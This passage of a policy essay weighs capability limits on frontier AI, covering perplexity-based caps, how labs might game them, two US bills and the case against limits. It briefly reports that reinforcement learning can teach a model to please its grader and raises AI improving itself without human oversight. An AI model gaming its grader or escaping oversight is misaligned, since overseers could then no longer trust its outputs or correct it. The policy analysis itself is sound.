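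The rule depends on what a company expects, which outsiders can't check. A company that wants to avoid the duties can lower its estimate slightly, and Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under the threshold. The rule also doesn't set how likely a doubling must be, so two honest people with the same forecast could disagree about whether the company "expects" one.

A better rule would state one. Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the danger arrives, and going without them would do damage H if it does. Adding them is worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

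pH > C

If the damage would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the company should act at any probability above 5%. It shouldn't wait until danger is more likely than not, which is what most people mean by "expect". Companies will be tempted to skew forecasts that cost them money, so a regulator should score these forecasts too.

### The proposal for rising limits

The limits a company sets for itself do not restrain competitors with looser ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay on the need to hold back the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. Mills reports that he repeated the point when Anthropic went public. The same month, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s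 chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their two principles are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a lab should have to show its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where it should be,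 who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details the proposal is a statement of intent, though a significant one from a company that says it paused work on its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost".

They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. The equivalence is exact because a program can use the model to store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A loss of 0.76 therefore means about 1.1 bits per token, and a better predictor needs fewer.

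Perplexity also has an important advantage when abilities are hard to predict. A company under a limit on hacking skill learns that it has crossed the line only after training the model. Under a limit on loss, it would usually know beforehand from its small training runs, so it could easily comply. But it is hard to decide where to set such a limit, because a model's specific abilities can't be predicted from its loss. The date when the limit would start to matter is also uncertain. By Cotra and Denain's figures, going from a loss of 0.76 to a limit of 0.70 would take less than five months at the 2026 pace, but almost three years at the earlier pace.

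Most existing rules set thresholds on computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. These thresholds also miss improvements in training efficiency. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations produces a model that used to need 10²⁶, but it falls below a threshold set at 10²⁶. The model's loss would still reflect the improvement, which is why a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, to computing power.

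### Objections to perplexity as the limit

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and welcomed work on shared measures. He wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and doubts a limit on loss would do this. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

A lab could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. More crudely, the lab could move 10% of the model's probability onto nonsense. Every correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.70 would score about 0.80, and the lab could undo the change with a line of code.

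Auditors who read the training code would catch that. Cases are harder when a company has a legitimate reason for the change. If a new way of splitting text produces 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss per token about 11% higher, or 0.78 instead of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but not every case has such a simple fix. For instance, Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear whether training models to predict several tokens at once counts as gaming.

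Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining gives labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiments on o3 suggest that it can teach a model to please its grader. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could therefore steer labs towards the method that makes models harder to trust.

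Labs could also spend the time finding better pretraining methods without using them. If a lab kept improving at OpenAI's recent pace during a year under the cap, it could then lower its loss by about 0.16 in a single model, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that the limit might last or loosen gradually. But they would also prefer to restrict research on better algorithms.

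On balance they support a cap on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance. This seems right if the cap is one of several limits. A second limit, on scores after all training, would cover reinforcement learning. A third, on how much research AI may lead, would address Kaplan's main worry more directly.

### Limits in law

Two proposals in Congress would make limits compulsory. The SAFE AI Act draft would let a regulator restrict how fast capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

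| | Altman and Brockman | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How far AI exceeds people | How fast capabilities grow | Superintelligence and its listed precursors |
| Who sets the limit | Not specified | The regulator | Congress |
| Can the limit rise? | Yes, with better safeguards | Yes, at the permitted pace | Only if Congress changes the law |

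Under a speed limit that let task length double only once a year, models could do tasks 2.8 times as long after 18 months, instead of about 23 times as long. But the regulator would need a stable measure of capability. METR's estimate of the task length GPT-5 could handle rose by 55% when METR changed its test tasks, and under a tight legal limit that change alone could have put OpenAI in breach.

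A ban on traits requires more foresight from developers. Claude Mythos Preview became very good at hacking without training aimed at hacking, so a company could build an illegal system by accident. Fear of doing so might keep companies well below the limit, as the sponsors presumably want, but it would still help companies to know where the limit is. Reason magazine criticized the ban in a November article, claiming in the headline that it would "criminalize today's AI".

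Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to obey because it concerns what a company does, and a company can know whether it has put AI in charge of its research even if it can't predict the result. The law would still have to define how much help from AI counts as AI building better AI, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research in August.

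### The case against limits

In an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against trying to stop superintelligence. They wrote that its potential benefits were tremendous, that building it got cheaper every year, and that more and more organisations were trying. They said stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Altman and Brockman's new proposal doesn't fully reverse that position, because it would slow AI's progress without ending it.

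The point about cost is strong. Suppose the cost of building a dangerous model falls by two-thirds a year. A model that costs $10 billion today, which only a few companies could afford, would cost about $370 million in three years and $40 million in five. An agreement among half a dozen labs could then delay the spread of such models by a few years at most, unless governments used that time to bring everyone else into the agreement.

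Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make capability limits harder to enforce. A government can forbid their developers to train stronger ones, but it can't recall copies already on people's computers, and anyone with enough chips can keep improving those copies through reinforcement learning. Foreign rivals could also ignore a purely American limit. These are good reasons to make limits international and to protect weights from theft, but weaker reasons to have no limits, because the strongest models still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

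Delay could also lead to deaths. If AI would produce treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed eight billion people by more than about one in 160,000. This calculation favours caution under almost any assumptions, which is a reason to distrust it, since it would justify nearly any delay to nearly any technology that somebody feared. Supporters of a limit should have to explain how it would reduce the risk, and by roughly how much.

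The fears could also be wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours can reliably do only about an hour of real work at OpenAI, and warnings based on the extrapolations would come far too early.

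This is good evidence against assuming that AI will soon run a research laboratory by itself. It is much less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked and a model can keep trying until one does. A limit on automated research could therefore start looser than one on hacking, and each could expire after six months unless new evidence justified renewing it.
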